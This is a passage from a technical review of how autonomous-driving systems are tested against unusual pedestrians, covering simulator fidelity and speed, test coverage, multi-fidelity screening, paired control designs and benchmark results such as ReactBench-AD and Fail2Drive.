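where λ sets the strength of the penalty. Take a man bent double under a sack, with a confidence of 0.30 and an implausibility of 0.1, and a man lying in mid-air, with a confidence of 0.05 and an implausibility of 0.9. Without a penalty, the search prefers the man in mid-air. With λ at 0.5 the totals are 0.35 and 0.50, so it prefers the man with the sack. But if λ is 10, both lose to an ordinary walker with a confidence of 0.95 and an implausibility of zero, and the search stops looking for unusual people at all.

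The implausibility score is the difficult part. It should measure whether the body could exist, whether something supports its weight and whether a person could move the way it does. A score based on how often each kind of person appears in a driving dataset would penalise wheelchair users for being rare.

Wang and colleagues instead keep pedestrians plausible by searching only among those their behaviour model can produce. To show why this matters, they adjusted the distance at which a simple driving program starts an emergency stop, once using their eight dangerous cases and once using an exaggerated jaywalker who may dash out, freeze in the road or run back. They then tested both versions on the same 100 human-like pedestrians.

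Both versions kept the time gap above 1.5 seconds. But the one adjusted to the jaywalker braked sharply in 38% of the tests and lost an average of 0.25 seconds per encounter, compared with 17% and 0.05 seconds for the one adjusted to the human-like cases. The comparison somewhat favours the human-like cases, because the eight used for the adjustment were also among the 100 in the final test. It also covers only one simple program at one crossing. Still, it gives developers a practical reason to care about plausibility, since fixing failures that no real pedestrian would cause can make a car brake too hard around real ones.

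## Realism, speed and coverage

Searching through thousands of unusual pedestrians requires a simulator that produces each scene quickly. Simulators gain speed mainly by computing less of what the vehicle's sensors would receive, and a detection failure can depend on any part they leave out.

### Simulators without sensor data

Object-level simulators leave out the sensors. *TerraZero* (Wu, Rangesh and colleagues, 2026) describes one from the company Applied Intuition. It stores the position, speed and size of every road user, updates them in small time steps, and records a collision when two of their bounding boxes overlap. The planner receives this information directly. In *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* (2026), for example, the planner gets the positions and speeds of the 63 nearest objects, with no label showing which are people.

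In a real vehicle, such information comes from the detector and the rest of the perception software, as *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* (2026) notes about the inputs to a similar simulator. An object-level test runs no detector and assumes that detection has already succeeded, so the vehicle can't miss a pedestrian. A woman in a wheelchair and a man in a dinosaur costume present the same test if their boxes have the same size and movement.

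Object-level simulators can still show the consequences of a missed detection. The tester can delete a child's bounding box for one second as she steps out and check whether the vehicle stops in time, or keep changing a pedestrian's class, as Uber's software did in Tempe. But the tester has to decide how long the miss lasts, and the simulation doesn't show how often it would happen.

*Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (Rowe, Girgis and colleagues, 2026) describes Gigapixel, a simulator built for training driving software. It produces camera images, but draws every vehicle, cyclist and pedestrian as a plain blue box. The researchers later adapt the software's perception to real images. That may be a good compromise for learning to drive, but Gigapixel can't test whether a detector recognises a crouching child, because it draws her as a small blue box.

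### What each renderer computes

Game engines usually draw images by rasterisation. They project the small faces of each mesh onto the image, colour each pixel from the nearest surface, and use shortcuts for shadows and reflections. Light that bounces off a red bus onto a pale coat may be missing or approximate.

Path tracing calculates such effects by following many random paths of light through the scene for each pixel and averaging the results. The noise falls with the square root of the number of paths, so halving it takes four times as many. The extra computation is worthwhile when lighting makes the person hard to detect, as with a cyclist in front of a wet road that reflects headlights. For a man in a dull coat on a cloudy day, path tracing probably makes little difference.

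Neural reconstructions mostly reproduce the light in the original recording instead of calculating it. Basic Gaussian splatting assumes an ideal camera that captures the whole image at once. Real vehicle cameras often have strongly curved wide-angle lenses and a rolling shutter, which reads the image row by row while the vehicle moves. *SplatAD* (2024) approximated the rolling shutter by shifting each Gaussian blob within the flat image, because projecting every blob from every camera position during the exposure would have taken too long. It was about ten times as fast as simulators that use radiance fields. In *SimULi*, Turki, Wu and colleagues (2025) added support for wide-angle lenses and still reported speeds 1.5 to 10 times those of earlier splatting methods.

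The importance of a missing effect such as rolling shutter depends on the actor. If a vehicle turns at 30 degrees per second and the example camera from earlier sections takes 30 milliseconds to read 900 rows, the view shifts sideways by about 18 pixels during the readout. A pedestrian who fills half the image's height will lean by 9 pixels, but the 46-pixel child at 30 metres will lean by only 1, so a tester interested in distant children can ignore the effect.

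The width of a lidar beam may matter more. Turki and colleagues explain that a beam can produce a return when only its edge touches a reflective surface, so traffic signs look bigger in lidar data than they are. The reflective strips on a safety vest could make a road worker look bigger too, and a simulator with infinitely thin beams would not reproduce this.

World models generate images that resemble their training videos rather than explicitly calculating light or optics, so testers have no list of the effects a model leaves out. Their realism can also decline during a test. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* measured the statistical difference between generated and real video in 20-second simulations, with lower scores meaning a closer match. The score rose from 95.5 in the first five seconds to 268.4 in the last five, so it makes sense to have the pedestrian step out early.

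### Published speeds

Two projects outside driving give absolute speeds for Gaussian splatting. *GaussGym* (2025) is a simulator for training legged robots, and *3D Gaussian Splatting for Efficient Retrospective Dynamic Scene Novel View Synthesis* (2026) describes a renderer for recorded moving scenes. In the table, an agent-step means moving one road user forward by one time step.

| System | Output | Speed | Hardware | Images | Source |
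|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerraZero | Positions of objects | 1.3 million agent-steps per second | One server GPU | None | Wu and colleagues |
| PufferDrive 2.0 | Positions of objects | 390,000 steps per second | One RTX 5090 | None | *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data* |
| Gigapixel | Images of plain boxes | 50,000 agent-steps per second | One A100 | Adjustable resolution | Rowe and colleagues |
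| GaussGym | Splatted images | 100,000 simulator steps per second | One RTX 4090 | One image per five control steps | *GaussGym* |
| TA-3DGS | Splatted images | 56 to 66 frames per second | One A40 | 1920 × 1080, one view | *3D Gaussian Splatting for Efficient Retrospective Dynamic Scene Novel View Synthesis* |
| CARLA with Autoware Mini | Lidar data and vehicle motion | One pedestrian test in 30 seconds | One RTX 4090 | Mainly lidar | Sorokin and colleagues |
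| OmniDreams, one camera | Generated video | 68 frames per second | One GB300 | 1280 × 704 | *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| OmniDreams, four cameras | Generated video | 12 frames per second per camera | One GB300 | 1280 × 704 | *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |
| OmniDreams, four cameras | Generated video | 105 frames per second per camera | Sixteen GB300s | 1280 × 704 | *NVIDIA OmniDreams* |

These figures count different things, which is one reason they can't be used as a ranking. GaussGym updates its cameras once every five robot control steps, so 100,000 steps correspond to at most about 20,000 images, spread over up to 4,096 simultaneous simulations. The CARLA figure covers a complete closed-loop test, including the driving software.

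Reported speeds can differ widely even when they use the same unit. *SceneFactory* (2026) quotes a peak of 2.3 million agent-steps per second for GPUDrive, an object-level simulator, on an A100. Wu and colleagues measured 22,000 on a server GPU, about a hundredth of that. They attribute the gap between GPUDrive's published speed and their own result to a more realistic configuration, but they were also comparing GPUDrive with their own simulator. Published counts also differ in whether they include parked vehicles or only vehicles the software controls.

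Rendering speed depends on both hardware and software. *MatrixSplat* (2026) timed the rendering step of the original splatting code at 279 frames per second on an RTX 4090, a gaming card, and 253 on an H100, a data-centre card. Better software raised the RTX 4090's speed to 660 frames per second.

Multiplying frame rate by pixels per frame removes the effect of resolution. TA-3DGS produces 116 to 136 million pixels per second, while OmniDreams with one camera produces about 61 million on a much more powerful GPU. The comparison is rough because the GPUs and scenes differ, but NVIDIA also says that OmniDreams needs much more computation than a reconstruction.

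Resolution affects both speed and detection. If a 120-degree camera spreads its view evenly over 1,280 columns, each degree covers about 10.7 pixels. The child who was 46 pixels tall at 30 metres is then about 24 pixels tall at the same distance. If a detector misses her in such a video, the cause may be the resolution rather than anything unusual about her.

The published speed and the best published quality may also come from different versions of a model. *NVIDIA OmniDreams* reaches the speeds in the table with a fast decoder, the part that turns the network's internal data into images. Replacing the original decoder with the fast one raised the statistical difference from real video from 24.8 to 45.4 and lowered an automatic vehicle detector's score on the generated images from 0.400 to 0.376.

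For large tests, the number of scenes completed per hour matters more than the time each scene takes. With four cameras, a 20-second OmniDreams scene takes about 48 seconds to generate on one GPU and 5.7 seconds on sixteen. But sixteen GPUs working separately would complete about 1,190 scenes per hour, compared with 640 if they worked together on one scene at a time. These figures exclude the time the driving software takes.

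### How many tests it takes to cover the space

Coverage is how much of a defined space of actors and conditions a set of tests has sampled. A modest library can already define a very large space. With 20 bodies, 30 poses, 40 outfits, 15 carried objects, 10 distances and 8 lighting conditions, the number of combinations is

20 × 30 × 40 × 15 × 10 × 8 = 28,800,000

Some of these are impossible (for example, a man lying in the road can't push a pram), but most are possible. The table shows how long different levels of coverage would take. The slowest speed is from the pedestrian test in CARLA.

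| Coverage | Minimum tests | At 100 per second | At one per second | At 30 seconds each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every pair of values | 1,200 | 12 seconds | 20 minutes | 10 hours |
| Every combination of three values | 24,000 | 4 minutes | 6.7 hours | 200 hours |
| Every full combination | 28.8 million | 80 hours | 8,000 hours | 240,000 hours (27 years) |

Covering every pair of values takes at least 1,200 tests, because each of the 40 outfits must appear with each of the 30 poses and a test can include only one outfit and one pose. A good design can cover most of the other pairs in the same tests. By the same reasoning, covering every combination of three values takes at least 40 × 30 × 20 = 24,000 tests.

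The two faster speeds are realistic for tests of single images. A ten-second closed-loop scene, however, needs 400 images if four cameras each record ten images per second. At 100 images per second, a renderer would take four seconds per scene, or 32,000 hours for all the combinations.

Adding parameters makes full coverage much harder but barely changes the minimum number of tests needed to cover every pair of values. If each person can also face in 12 directions, the number of combinations rises to 345.6 million, while the minimum for pairs is still 1,200. Adding a neglected property, such as the direction a person faces, is therefore usually better than testing every combination of a shorter list, even though covering pairs can miss failures that occur only when three parameters have particular values.

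### Real failures per hour

A fast simulator can try more scenes, but more of its failures may be false alarms, meaning that they don't occur in reality. The useful output is

real failures per hour = scenes per hour × share that fail × share of those failures that reproduce in reality

The following numbers are invented to show how this works:

| | Fast simulator | Slow simulator |
|---|---|---|
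| Scenes per hour | 10,000 | 100 |
| Share that fail | 2% | 2% |
| Simulated failures | 200 | 2 |
| Share that reproduce in reality | 20% | 90% |
| Real failures | 40 | 1.8 |
| False alarms | 160 | 0.2 |

The fast simulator finds 22 times as many real failures per hour as the slow one, even though four out of five of its failures are false alarms. But engineers have to check which failures are real, and when their time is the limit, the slow simulator is much better. If each check takes half an hour, an engineer can examine 80 failures in a 40-hour week. About 16 of those would be real if they came from the fast simulator, compared with 72 from the slow one, which could produce all 80 in the same 40 hours.

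The formula also omits false confidence, which Lambertenghi and colleagues define as a simulator's failure to expose problems that occur in the real system. Suppose a detector misses road workers at night because their retroreflective strips overexpose the camera image, and the fast simulator draws the strips as light grey cloth. The failure will never appear in the fast simulator, however many scenes the tester runs. A slow simulator that models the strips and the camera's exposure could find it. If one scene in 1,000 produces the failure, the slow simulator would need ten hours on average to find it at 100 scenes per hour.

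None of this affects the calculated yield, because the share of failures that reproduce is calculated only from failures already found in the simulator. A developer who chose a simulator by yield alone would pick the fast one and miss the problem with the vests.

Sorokin and colleagues found something similar when they simulated a car cutting in front of the ego vehicle. They ran 3,675 tests in a simplified simulator over six searches, but none of the failures they found there occurred again in the detailed simulator. Using the detailed simulator alone, they ran about half as many tests and found 772 failures. The simplified simulator gave the driving software the true positions of other road users and used a simpler model of vehicle motion. The results don't show which of these simplifications hid the failures, but running more tests in the simplified simulator would probably not have helped.

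### Fast runs to screen, slow runs to confirm

Multi-fidelity testing uses fast, low-fidelity simulations to screen scenes and slower, high-fidelity ones to confirm the results. In the invented example, one hour of fast simulation produces 200 failures, and the slow simulator can rerun them in two hours. If the reruns confirm the real failures and rule out most of the false alarms, the tester has nearly 40 real failures after three hours. The slow simulator alone would need about 22 hours to find as many.

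SimFusion, one of the search programs compared in the previous section, refines this idea by predicting when the cheap simulator is good enough. Sorokin and colleagues used it as follows:

1. They ran 592 scenes in both a simplified and a detailed simulator, and recorded whether the two agreed that the scene was a failure. The scenes covered a crossing pedestrian, a car cutting in, and a lane change on a highway.
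2. For each situation, they trained a classifier to predict from the scene's parameters whether the simulators would agree.
3. During the search, they used the simplified simulator if the predicted probability of agreement was above 0.8, and the detailed one otherwise.
4. They checked every failure from the simplified simulator in the detailed one.

Across the three situations, SimFusion found on average 2.1 times as many confirmed failures as the detailed simulator alone in the same time. It also used 31% fewer detailed simulations, 3,085 instead of 4,500. "Confirmed" means that the failure also occurred in the detailed simulator, not on a road.

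SimFusion's time savings depend on reusing its training scenes across searches. In the pedestrian tests, it took 44 seconds per confirmed failure, compared with about 142 for the detailed simulator alone. Collecting the paired training scenes took another 7.4 hours, which raises SimFusion's figure to 62 seconds when spread over six searches. For a single search, the figure would be about 152 seconds, slightly slower than the detailed simulator alone.

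The classifier also contributed less than the headline figures may suggest. When Sorokin and colleagues compared SimFusion with choosing between the two simulators at random, its advantage was only 17% for Autoware Mini and 22% for the highway system. On the highway, SimFusion found about 44 failures per search and the detailed simulator alone found 16, so random choice must have found about 36. Most of that gain therefore came from mixing fast and slow runs, and a smaller part came from predicting which simulator to use. The comparison doesn't support crediting the classifier with most of the improvement, as the researchers do.

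### Failures lost in screening

Screening misses a failure when a scene passes in the simplified simulator but would have failed in the detailed one. Sorokin and colleagues took a sample of scenes that had passed in the simplified simulator and ran them in the detailed one. In the pedestrian tests 20% of them failed, and in the highway tests 16% did.

The paired scenes help explain this. The two simulators agreed on 62% of scenes for one driving system and 79% for the other, but mostly on passes. Both reported a failure in only 1.7% of scenes, and the simplified simulator found at most a quarter of the failures that the detailed one found. (The paper's text gives Autoware Mini the higher rate of agreement, but the precision and recall figures in its footnote imply the reverse.)

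The problem could be worse for unusual pedestrians. SimFusion's classifier for the pedestrian tests used only the search's three parameters, which describe speed and distance. If a tester added costumes but didn't include them in the classifier's inputs, the classifier would make the same prediction for a pedestrian in a grey coat and one in an inflatable dinosaur suit. The simplified simulator would then give the planner both pedestrians' true positions and pass both tests.

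Suppose 1,000 scenes include 20 real failures, five caused by timing and 15 by appearance. Object-level screening can find at most the five timing failures. It discards the 15 appearance failures, which the test was meant to find, before any detector receives an image of the pedestrians involved.

A tester can still use object-level runs to remove scenes in which the pedestrian never comes near the vehicle's path, and then render the rest. If the tester saves time by rendering them at low resolution first, it is better for this version to be too hard for the detector than too easy. Halving the resolution makes the child at 30 metres cover as few pixels as she normally would at 60 metres. This will cause extra misses, but the tester can rerun those scenes at full resolution, whereas a failure that doesn't show up at low resolution won't be found. Lower resolution can also make detection easier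 by blurring a striped costume that would have confused the detector, so it helps to rerun low-confidence detections as well as misses.

The tester should also run a random sample of the passed scenes in the slow simulator. If 300 of them produce no failures, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of all the passed scenes would fail there. At 100 scenes per hour, this takes three hours. But if the screen has passed 10,000 scenes, it could still have missed up to about 100 failures. The sample also can't reveal failures caused by effects that the slow simulator leaves out too.

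## Scoring detection and braking

### An ordinary person as the control

Suppose a tester composites a man in an inflatable dinosaur costume into 200 recorded street scenes, and the detector misses him in 40 of them. The tester can't tell from this 20% miss rate whether the costume is unfamiliar to the detector or the insertion looks wrong, for instance because the man's outline is sharper than everything around it.

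To separate them, the tester makes a second version of each scene, using the same method to insert an ordinary walker at the same place. If the detector misses the walker in 16 of the 200 scenes, or 8%, the difference is

20% − 8% = 12 percentage points

Some of the misses in the 8% come from the insertion, and others would also happen with a real walker at that spot. Subtracting the 8% removes both, so the remaining 12 points are due to the costume, provided that insertion flaws affect both versions equally.

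Because the scenes come in pairs, the tester can also count how the results combine:

| | Costume detected | Costume missed |
|---|---|---|
| Walker detected | 154 | 30 |
| Walker missed | 6 | 10 |

The 12-point difference comes from the 36 scenes in which the results differ: (30 − 6) / 200 = 12%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 18 points. With 20 pairs and the same proportions, the margin would be about 18 points either way, and the tester couldn't rule out that the costume has no effect. The ten scenes in which the detector misses both people are worth checking by eye, since the problem may be the location or the way the people were inserted.

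The condition about insertion flaws is hard to meet because the two assets may have different flaws. Both should come from the same library if possible. In the construction-site experiment described earlier, the choice of human models alone made a bigger difference than the costume does here.

Even when both versions have the same flaw, it can cause more misses in one than in the other. Suppose every insertion lowers the detector's confidence by 0.1, and the detector reports a person only above 0.5. An ordinary walker drops from 0.92 to 0.82 and is still detected. The man in the costume drops from 0.58 to 0.48, so the detector misses him, although it would have found him on a real street. In the subtraction, this miss is then counted as an effect of the costume. It helps to record the confidence along with the result, because the insertion is more likely to have caused a miss just below the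 threshold than a miss at 0.05.

### Hazards in the path of six driving models

End-to-end software may not output boxes to match, so the tester has to score its planned path instead. *ReactBench-AD* does this for six recent models. Four of them, AutoVLA, ReCogDrive and NVIDIA's Alpamayo 1.5 and Alpamayo 2, are vision-language-action models (VLAs), which start from a network trained on images and text and learn to output a path. The other two, DriveWAM and SimWAM, are world-action models, which start from a video generator.

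The researchers used 3,228 real driving samples from NAVSIM, a widely used planning benchmark, and 1,045 from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-Autonomous-Vehicles dataset, all with the ego vehicle travelling at 5 to 40 km/h. They made versions of each sample with a standing pedestrian, a crossing pedestrian and a stationary car, using 42 human and seven vehicle assets. The people stand or walk normally and are dangerous because of their position.

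That position depends on a look-ahead time, τ, of 0.5, 1.0, 1.5 or 2.0 seconds. The researchers placed each object where the front bumper of the recorded vehicle was τ seconds later, and timed the crossing pedestrian to arrive there at that moment. A model that copies the recorded driver therefore always hits the object. For a vehicle at constant speed v, the object is v × τ ahead, and stopping in that distance takes a deceleration of

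v² / (2 × v × τ) = v / (2τ)

At 40 km/h (11.1 m/s), the required deceleration is 2.8 m/s² with two seconds of warning, which is moderate braking. With half a second of warning, it is 11.1 m/s², more than the roughly 8 m/s² that a car can manage on a dry road.

A model may plan a short path for some other reason, such as a red light, and so avoid the pedestrian without responding to her. To allow for this, *ReactBench-AD* calculates an edit effect:

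ΔM = M(y<sub>E</sub>; S<sub>E</sub>) − M(y<sub>O</sub>; S<sub>E</sub>)

The symbols have these meanings:

- S<sub>E</sub> is the edited scene, with the object in it.
- y<sub>E</sub> is the model's plan for the edited scene.
- y<sub>O</sub> is its plan for the original scene, without the object.
- M is any score, such as whether the plan is safe.

Both plans are scored against the inserted object, even though the object was absent from the model's input for y<sub>O</sub>. The second term is therefore the result for a model that ignores the object. For example, with a standing pedestrian two seconds ahead in the NVIDIA data, 2.3% of Alpamayo 1.5's original plans would have been safe by chance. When the pedestrian was visible, 38.0% of its plans were safe, so the edit effect is 35.7 percentage points.

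A safe plan here is one that causes no collision in its first four seconds. On NAVSIM, which has the necessary maps, it must also stay on the drivable road. The table gives the share of safe plans at two seconds, the longest warning, with the edit effect in brackets:

| Model and data | Crossing pedestrian | Standing pedestrian | Stationary car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpamayo 1.5, NVIDIA data | 37.8% (+35.1) | 38.0% (+35.7) | 27.4% (+25.6) |
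| Alpamayo 2, NVIDIA data | 36.2% (+34.1) | 18.1% (+15.9) | 27.2% (+25.2) |
| Alpamayo 1.5, NAVSIM | 14.6% (+8.7) | 22.7% (+17.6) | 32.5% (+28.8) |
| Alpamayo 2, NAVSIM | 18.9% (+8.4) | 23.5% (+12.3) | 32.6% (+22.4) |
| AutoVLA, NAVSIM | 1.2% (+0.9) | 1.3% (+1.0) | 3.8% (+3.3) |
| ReCogDrive, NAVSIM | 0.7% (+0.4) | 0.7% (+0.4) | 2.0% (+1.9) |
| DriveWAM, NAVSIM | 0.3% (+0.1) | 2.2% (+2.1) | 5.8% (+5.6) |
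| SimWAM, NAVSIM | 0.6% (+0.2) | 1.1% (+0.7) | 2.4% (+2.3) |

Even in the best case, 62% of plans remained unsafe. The Alpamayo results are less reliable on NAVSIM than on NVIDIA's data, because the NAVSIM inputs came from fewer cameras than the models are designed for and had frames 0.5 seconds apart instead of 0.1.

Physical limits on braking explain very little of this. Some collisions were unavoidable even with full braking, but only at half a second, and excluding them changed the edit effects by at most 0.2 points. When both plans ended in a collision, the four weaker models reduced the speed at contact by less than 2 km/h, while Alpamayo 1.5 reduced it by up to 10 km/h. With a crossing pedestrian, about 35% of AutoVLA's plans shifted by less than 5 cm on average, so in those cases AutoVLA effectively did not respond to her.

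### Could the compositing be to blame?

The inserted people are not fully photorealistic, so the models might have treated them as image errors. D-FINE-X, a standard object detector, found 99.3% of the inserted objects in the edited front-camera images. A detection counted only if the box had a confidence of at least 0.5, matched the object at an IoU of at least 0.5 and had no counterpart in the original image. The lowest detection rate was 95.7%, for standing pedestrians two seconds ahead in the NVIDIA data.

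This makes it unlikely that the objects were unrecognisable. But the driving models don't use D-FINE-X, and their networks might be more sensitive to flaws in the compositing.

The second check therefore used real obstacles. The researchers found 308 NAVSIM scenes with a nearly stationary vehicle 5 to 15 metres ahead. They changed only the speed and past movement given to the model, so that the ego vehicle seemed to be approaching too fast. They did this with ReCogDrive, DriveWAM and SimWAM, which use a single camera frame. Several frames would have contradicted the false speed.

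None of the three models produced a safe plan with one second of warning or less. With 1.5 seconds, at most 1% of their plans were safe, although braking at 3 m/s² would have been enough. With two seconds, the share rose to between 23% and 29%.

That last range is well above the 2% to 6% for composited cars in the table. The low speeds in the real scenes, with a median of 12 km/h at two seconds, may explain the difference, but the compositing may also have had some effect. At shorter warnings, these models clearly fail to brake for real cars too. The check does not directly show how they respond to real pedestrians.

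### Recognising a hazard without braking for it

The two Alpamayo models write a short explanation before they plan a path, which gives some evidence of where the response fails. When the researchers inserted a pedestrian, the explanation usually changed to an instruction to slow down or stop, and mentioned the pedestrian. In most cases the planned path still didn't slow the car enough to avoid her.

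With the standing pedestrian, for example, Alpamayo 1.5 described her as standing in the lane in 60% of cases and Alpamayo 2 in 56%, but Alpamayo 1.5 produced more than twice as many safe plans at two seconds because it braked more. By the last half second of the plan, Alpamayo 1.5 was on average 13.0 km/h slower than in its original plan, and Alpamayo 2 only 7.7 km/h slower.

For stationary cars, by contrast, the models' descriptions were often wrong. Alpamayo 1.5 described the inserted car as stationary only 33% of the time, and Alpamayo 2 only 24%. Alpamayo 1.5 most often responded by keeping its distance, which would be sensible behind a moving car.

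To test how much the text matters, the researchers gave each model the images from one version of a scene and the explanation from the other. Including the object in the images improved safety more than mentioning it in the explanation, although a correct explanation also helped once the object was visible. Replacing the text with an order to stop immediately raised the share of Alpamayo 1.5's plans that avoided a collision by 7 to 15 percentage points, but more than half still ended in one. Alpamayo 2 hardly responded to the order.

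A correct sentence about a pedestrian doesn't prove that the model has all the information it needs to brake. "Slow down for the pedestrian ahead" is true whether the pedestrian is 8 or 40 metres away, but the required braking is very different. *Perceives but Doesn't Brake* (2026) reports that information about the hazard is present in Alpamayo 1.5's internal representation of the images and in its text, but has little influence on braking. When the researchers added a constraint during path generation, without retraining the path generator, the share of plans in which the vehicle ran into the hazard area fell from 58.1% to 14.5%. Braking also came to depend more on the distance to the obstacle than on the vehicle's own speed. So Alpamayo 1.5 can generate a safe path, but recognising a hazard doesn't reliably lead it to do so.

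### Teaching one model to brake

Ordinary driving data contains very little emergency braking, and further training on it may weaken the response. *ReactBench-AD* compared ReCogDrive after each of three training stages, at speeds below 20 km/h. Its score on the standard NAVSIM test rose from 84.1 to 86.5 and then 90.8, while the edit effect for a stationary car two seconds ahead fell from 10.4 points to 4.9 and then 3.3. The first two versions differ in how they output a path, so training alone may not explain the drop from 10.4 to 4.9.

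The researchers then tried to teach ReCogDrive to brake. Rewarding it for good plans looked unpromising because, when they sampled 32 plans in each of 300 hazardous scenes, only 1.3% of the scenes had a safe plan that the reward would have reinforced. They therefore wrote the correct plans themselves. Each one follows the recorded path but brakes at a constant rate, up to 8 m/s², to stop a metre before the object.

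A model trained only on these examples could learn to brake whenever an image shows signs of compositing. To prevent this, the researchers made an equal number of harmless scenes by inserting the same people and cars about 4 metres to the side of the vehicle's path, and kept the recorded driving as the correct answer. These scenes have the same insertion flaws without the danger, so they serve the same purpose as an ordinary walker inserted into a detection test. A third set contained unedited scenes.

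They retrained only the part of ReCogDrive that outputs the path, in 276 training steps. The edit effect, averaged over all objects and look-ahead times on NAVSIM, rose from 0.5 to 41.4 points. The score on ordinary driving fell slightly, from 86.2 to 86.0. On the original scenes, the retrained model planned to travel a distance at least 20% shorter in only 0.9% of cases, so it had not simply learned to drive slowly.

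The retrained model also improved on things that were not in the training scenes. In 291 scenes with an inserted standing camel, horse, cow, roe deer or sheep, retraining raised the edit effect from 0.1 to 28.1 points. In the 308 scenes with real stationary vehicles, it raised the share of safe plans from 6.8% to 54.2%. Those images had no compositing flaws that the model could have been responding to.

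Because the part that processes images stayed fixed, it must already have contained enough information to tell that something was in the way. A fairly small set of braking examples may therefore help with many kinds of unusual actor. But the gap between 28.1 points for animals and 41.4 overall doesn't measure how much harder unfamiliar bodies are, because the overall figure covers cars and people in all 3,228 samples. A fair comparison would use standing pedestrians in the same 291 scenes.

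### Removing real pedestrians and painting in hazards

Another way to avoid doubts about inserted people is to start with a real pedestrian and remove her, so that any editing flaws are in the version without her. Yang, Huang and colleagues did this in *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026), with 246 NAVSIM scenes and six driving models, including AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5. After the edits, a separate detector found a person in only 8.5% of the images. The team also pasted similar patches onto empty road, and estimated that editing flaws accounted for 5% to 17% of the change in the models' plans.

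The recorded vehicle was stationary in most of these scenes, so Yang and colleagues also gave the models false speeds of 4 and 8 metres per second. They selected the 787 cases in which the plan made without the pedestrian would have come within a metre of her. A response counted as genuine avoidance if adding the pedestrian changed the plan by at least half a metre and increased the distance from her by at least half a metre. Only 15 cases (1.9%) met both criteria.

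This figure probably exaggerates the problem for some models. AutoVLA and Alpamayo 1.5 receive several past frames that show a stationary vehicle, while their speed input is that of a moving one. At the recorded speeds, one of 53 cases counted as avoidance, which is the same rate but from a very small sample.

The removal test also shows why a low collision rate can be misleading. In a related test on nuScenes images, a model called DiffusionDrive planned to travel only half as far as the human driver did, so it rarely reached the pedestrian. At 8 metres per second, its collision rate was 7.6% when she was visible and 9.2% when the team had removed her from the images. Most of its apparent safety therefore came from short plans, and could disappear if a developer later trained it to drive at a normal speed.

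*ExceptionDrive* (Luo, Sun and colleagues, 2026) added hazards to nuScenes images with an image editor that follows written instructions. Its 3,181 pairs cover 21 kinds of hazard, including hidden pedestrians who emerge into the road and collapsed road surfaces. In a manual check, 163 of 168 sampled edits passed. All seven planners tested entered the hazard area in at least 78% of cases, and the worst did so in 92%.

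These unsafe rates are hard to compare with an edit effect because they are calculated only from the plan for the edited image, without subtracting the result for the original plan. Luo and colleagues also had to estimate the position of each painted hazard from the images, whereas a composited 3D asset has a known position. Their results are still useful for interpreting a changed plan, which shows that the model responded to something but may be no safer than the original. The model Impromptu VLA changed its plans more than any other, by an average of 2.2 metres, yet entered the hazard area in 79% of cases.

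### Unfamiliar actors in a closed loop

None of these tests lets the vehicle drive on and correct an early mistake. *Fail2Drive* (Gerstenecker, Geiger and Renz, 2026) tests complete driving in the CARLA simulator. Its 200 routes average 219 metres and are grouped into 100 pairs. Both routes in a pair have the same location and traffic, but one includes a scenario from one of 17 classes that don't appear in CARLA's standard tests. The release includes 17 animated animals.

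They ran seven learned driving models on every route with three random seeds. The share of routes completed successfully fell by an average of about 15 percentage points, or 22.8% in relative terms. SimLingo's share, for example, fell from 79.3% to 55.0%, a drop of 24.3 percentage points, or 30.6% in relative terms.

The new routes were possible to complete. A rule-based program given the true positions of all objects succeeded on 95.3% of them, compared with 97.0% of the familiar routes.

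For a closer analysis, Gerstenecker and colleagues used the four models that drove well on familiar routes. They combined the success rate with CARLA's driving score, which deducts points for collisions and other infractions, by taking the harmonic mean. The results fall into four groups:

| What the vehicle has to do | Examples | Average fall in combined score |
|---|---|---|
| Behave in a new way | Follow people walking in its lane; wait at a fully blocked road | 53.6% |
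| Steer around something | Unfamiliar obstacles; cars parked at odd angles | 33.6% |
| Slow down or stop | Animals crossing; partly covered stop signs | 7.2% |
| Carry on normally | A crowd on the sidewalk; a printed picture of a child | 4.4% |

The worst result involving people came from small groups walking along the ego vehicle's lane. Vehicles often approached the groups too closely and hit them when they paused. SimLingo's combined score fell from 98.5 to 19.7, and it collided in 87% of cases. It planned to slow down, but the text it produces alongside its driving often described a car or cyclist that wasn't there.

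This test is paired with an empty road. The comparison shows that SimLingo can drive along the street but can't cope with people walking there. It doesn't show how much of the drop in performance comes from their being pedestrians, because any slow road user in the lane would make the route harder. A cyclist or a slow vehicle moving at the same speed would have been a better control. SimLingo's text included cars and cyclists that weren't there, which suggests that it was applying something it had learned about other road users, but this is weaker evidence than a matched pair.

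The animal tests have a better control because the paired route has an ordinary pedestrian crossing at the same place. HiP-AD and TransFuser++, two models that output boxes as well as a path, were more likely to detect and respond correctly to animals with long, clearly visible legs, such as deer and zebras. They often misclassified or ignored compact animals such as pigs and crocodiles. HiP-AD sometimes drew a pedestrian's box around an animal's legs alone. This suggests that it relies on leg-like shapes and could be worse at detecting a wheelchair user or someone in a long coat, although Fail2Drive did not test either.

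Performance fell by only 7.2%, however, in the group of tests that includes the animals. That group also includes the stop signs, a car that brakes without brake lights and pedestrians who step out from behind unfamiliar objects, so the figure doesn't isolate animals. The models may have done much worse than average on the compact animals, but Gerstenecker and colleagues give no separate rates by body shape. The moderate fall is still evidence that an unfamiliar appearance doesn't always make a driving model fail. In these tests, the models had far more trouble when they had to behave in a new way.

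### When detection, plan and outcome disagree

*ReactBench-AD* and Fail2Drive both use pairs, but the pairs differ in what they hold constant:

| | *ReactBench-AD* | Fail2Drive |
|---|---|---|
| Images | Real, with one composited object | Simulated throughout |
| Difference within a pair | Object present or absent | Usually an unfamiliar situation against a familiar one or an empty road |
| Response | One plan, scored over four seconds | Driving along a whole route |
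| What the pair isolates | The effect of the object on the plan | The effect of the new situation on the driving |

Neither design measures how much an unusual appearance affects a response on real images. A tester could measure this by combining the designs and making three versions of each recorded scene: one without an insert, one with an ordinary pedestrian, and one with an unusual pedestrian. If the ordinary pedestrian raised the share of safe plans from 2% to 38%, and a person in a costume raised it only to 26%, the edit effects would be 36 and 24 points. The costume would account for the 12-point difference if the detection test's condition about insertion flaws also held here.

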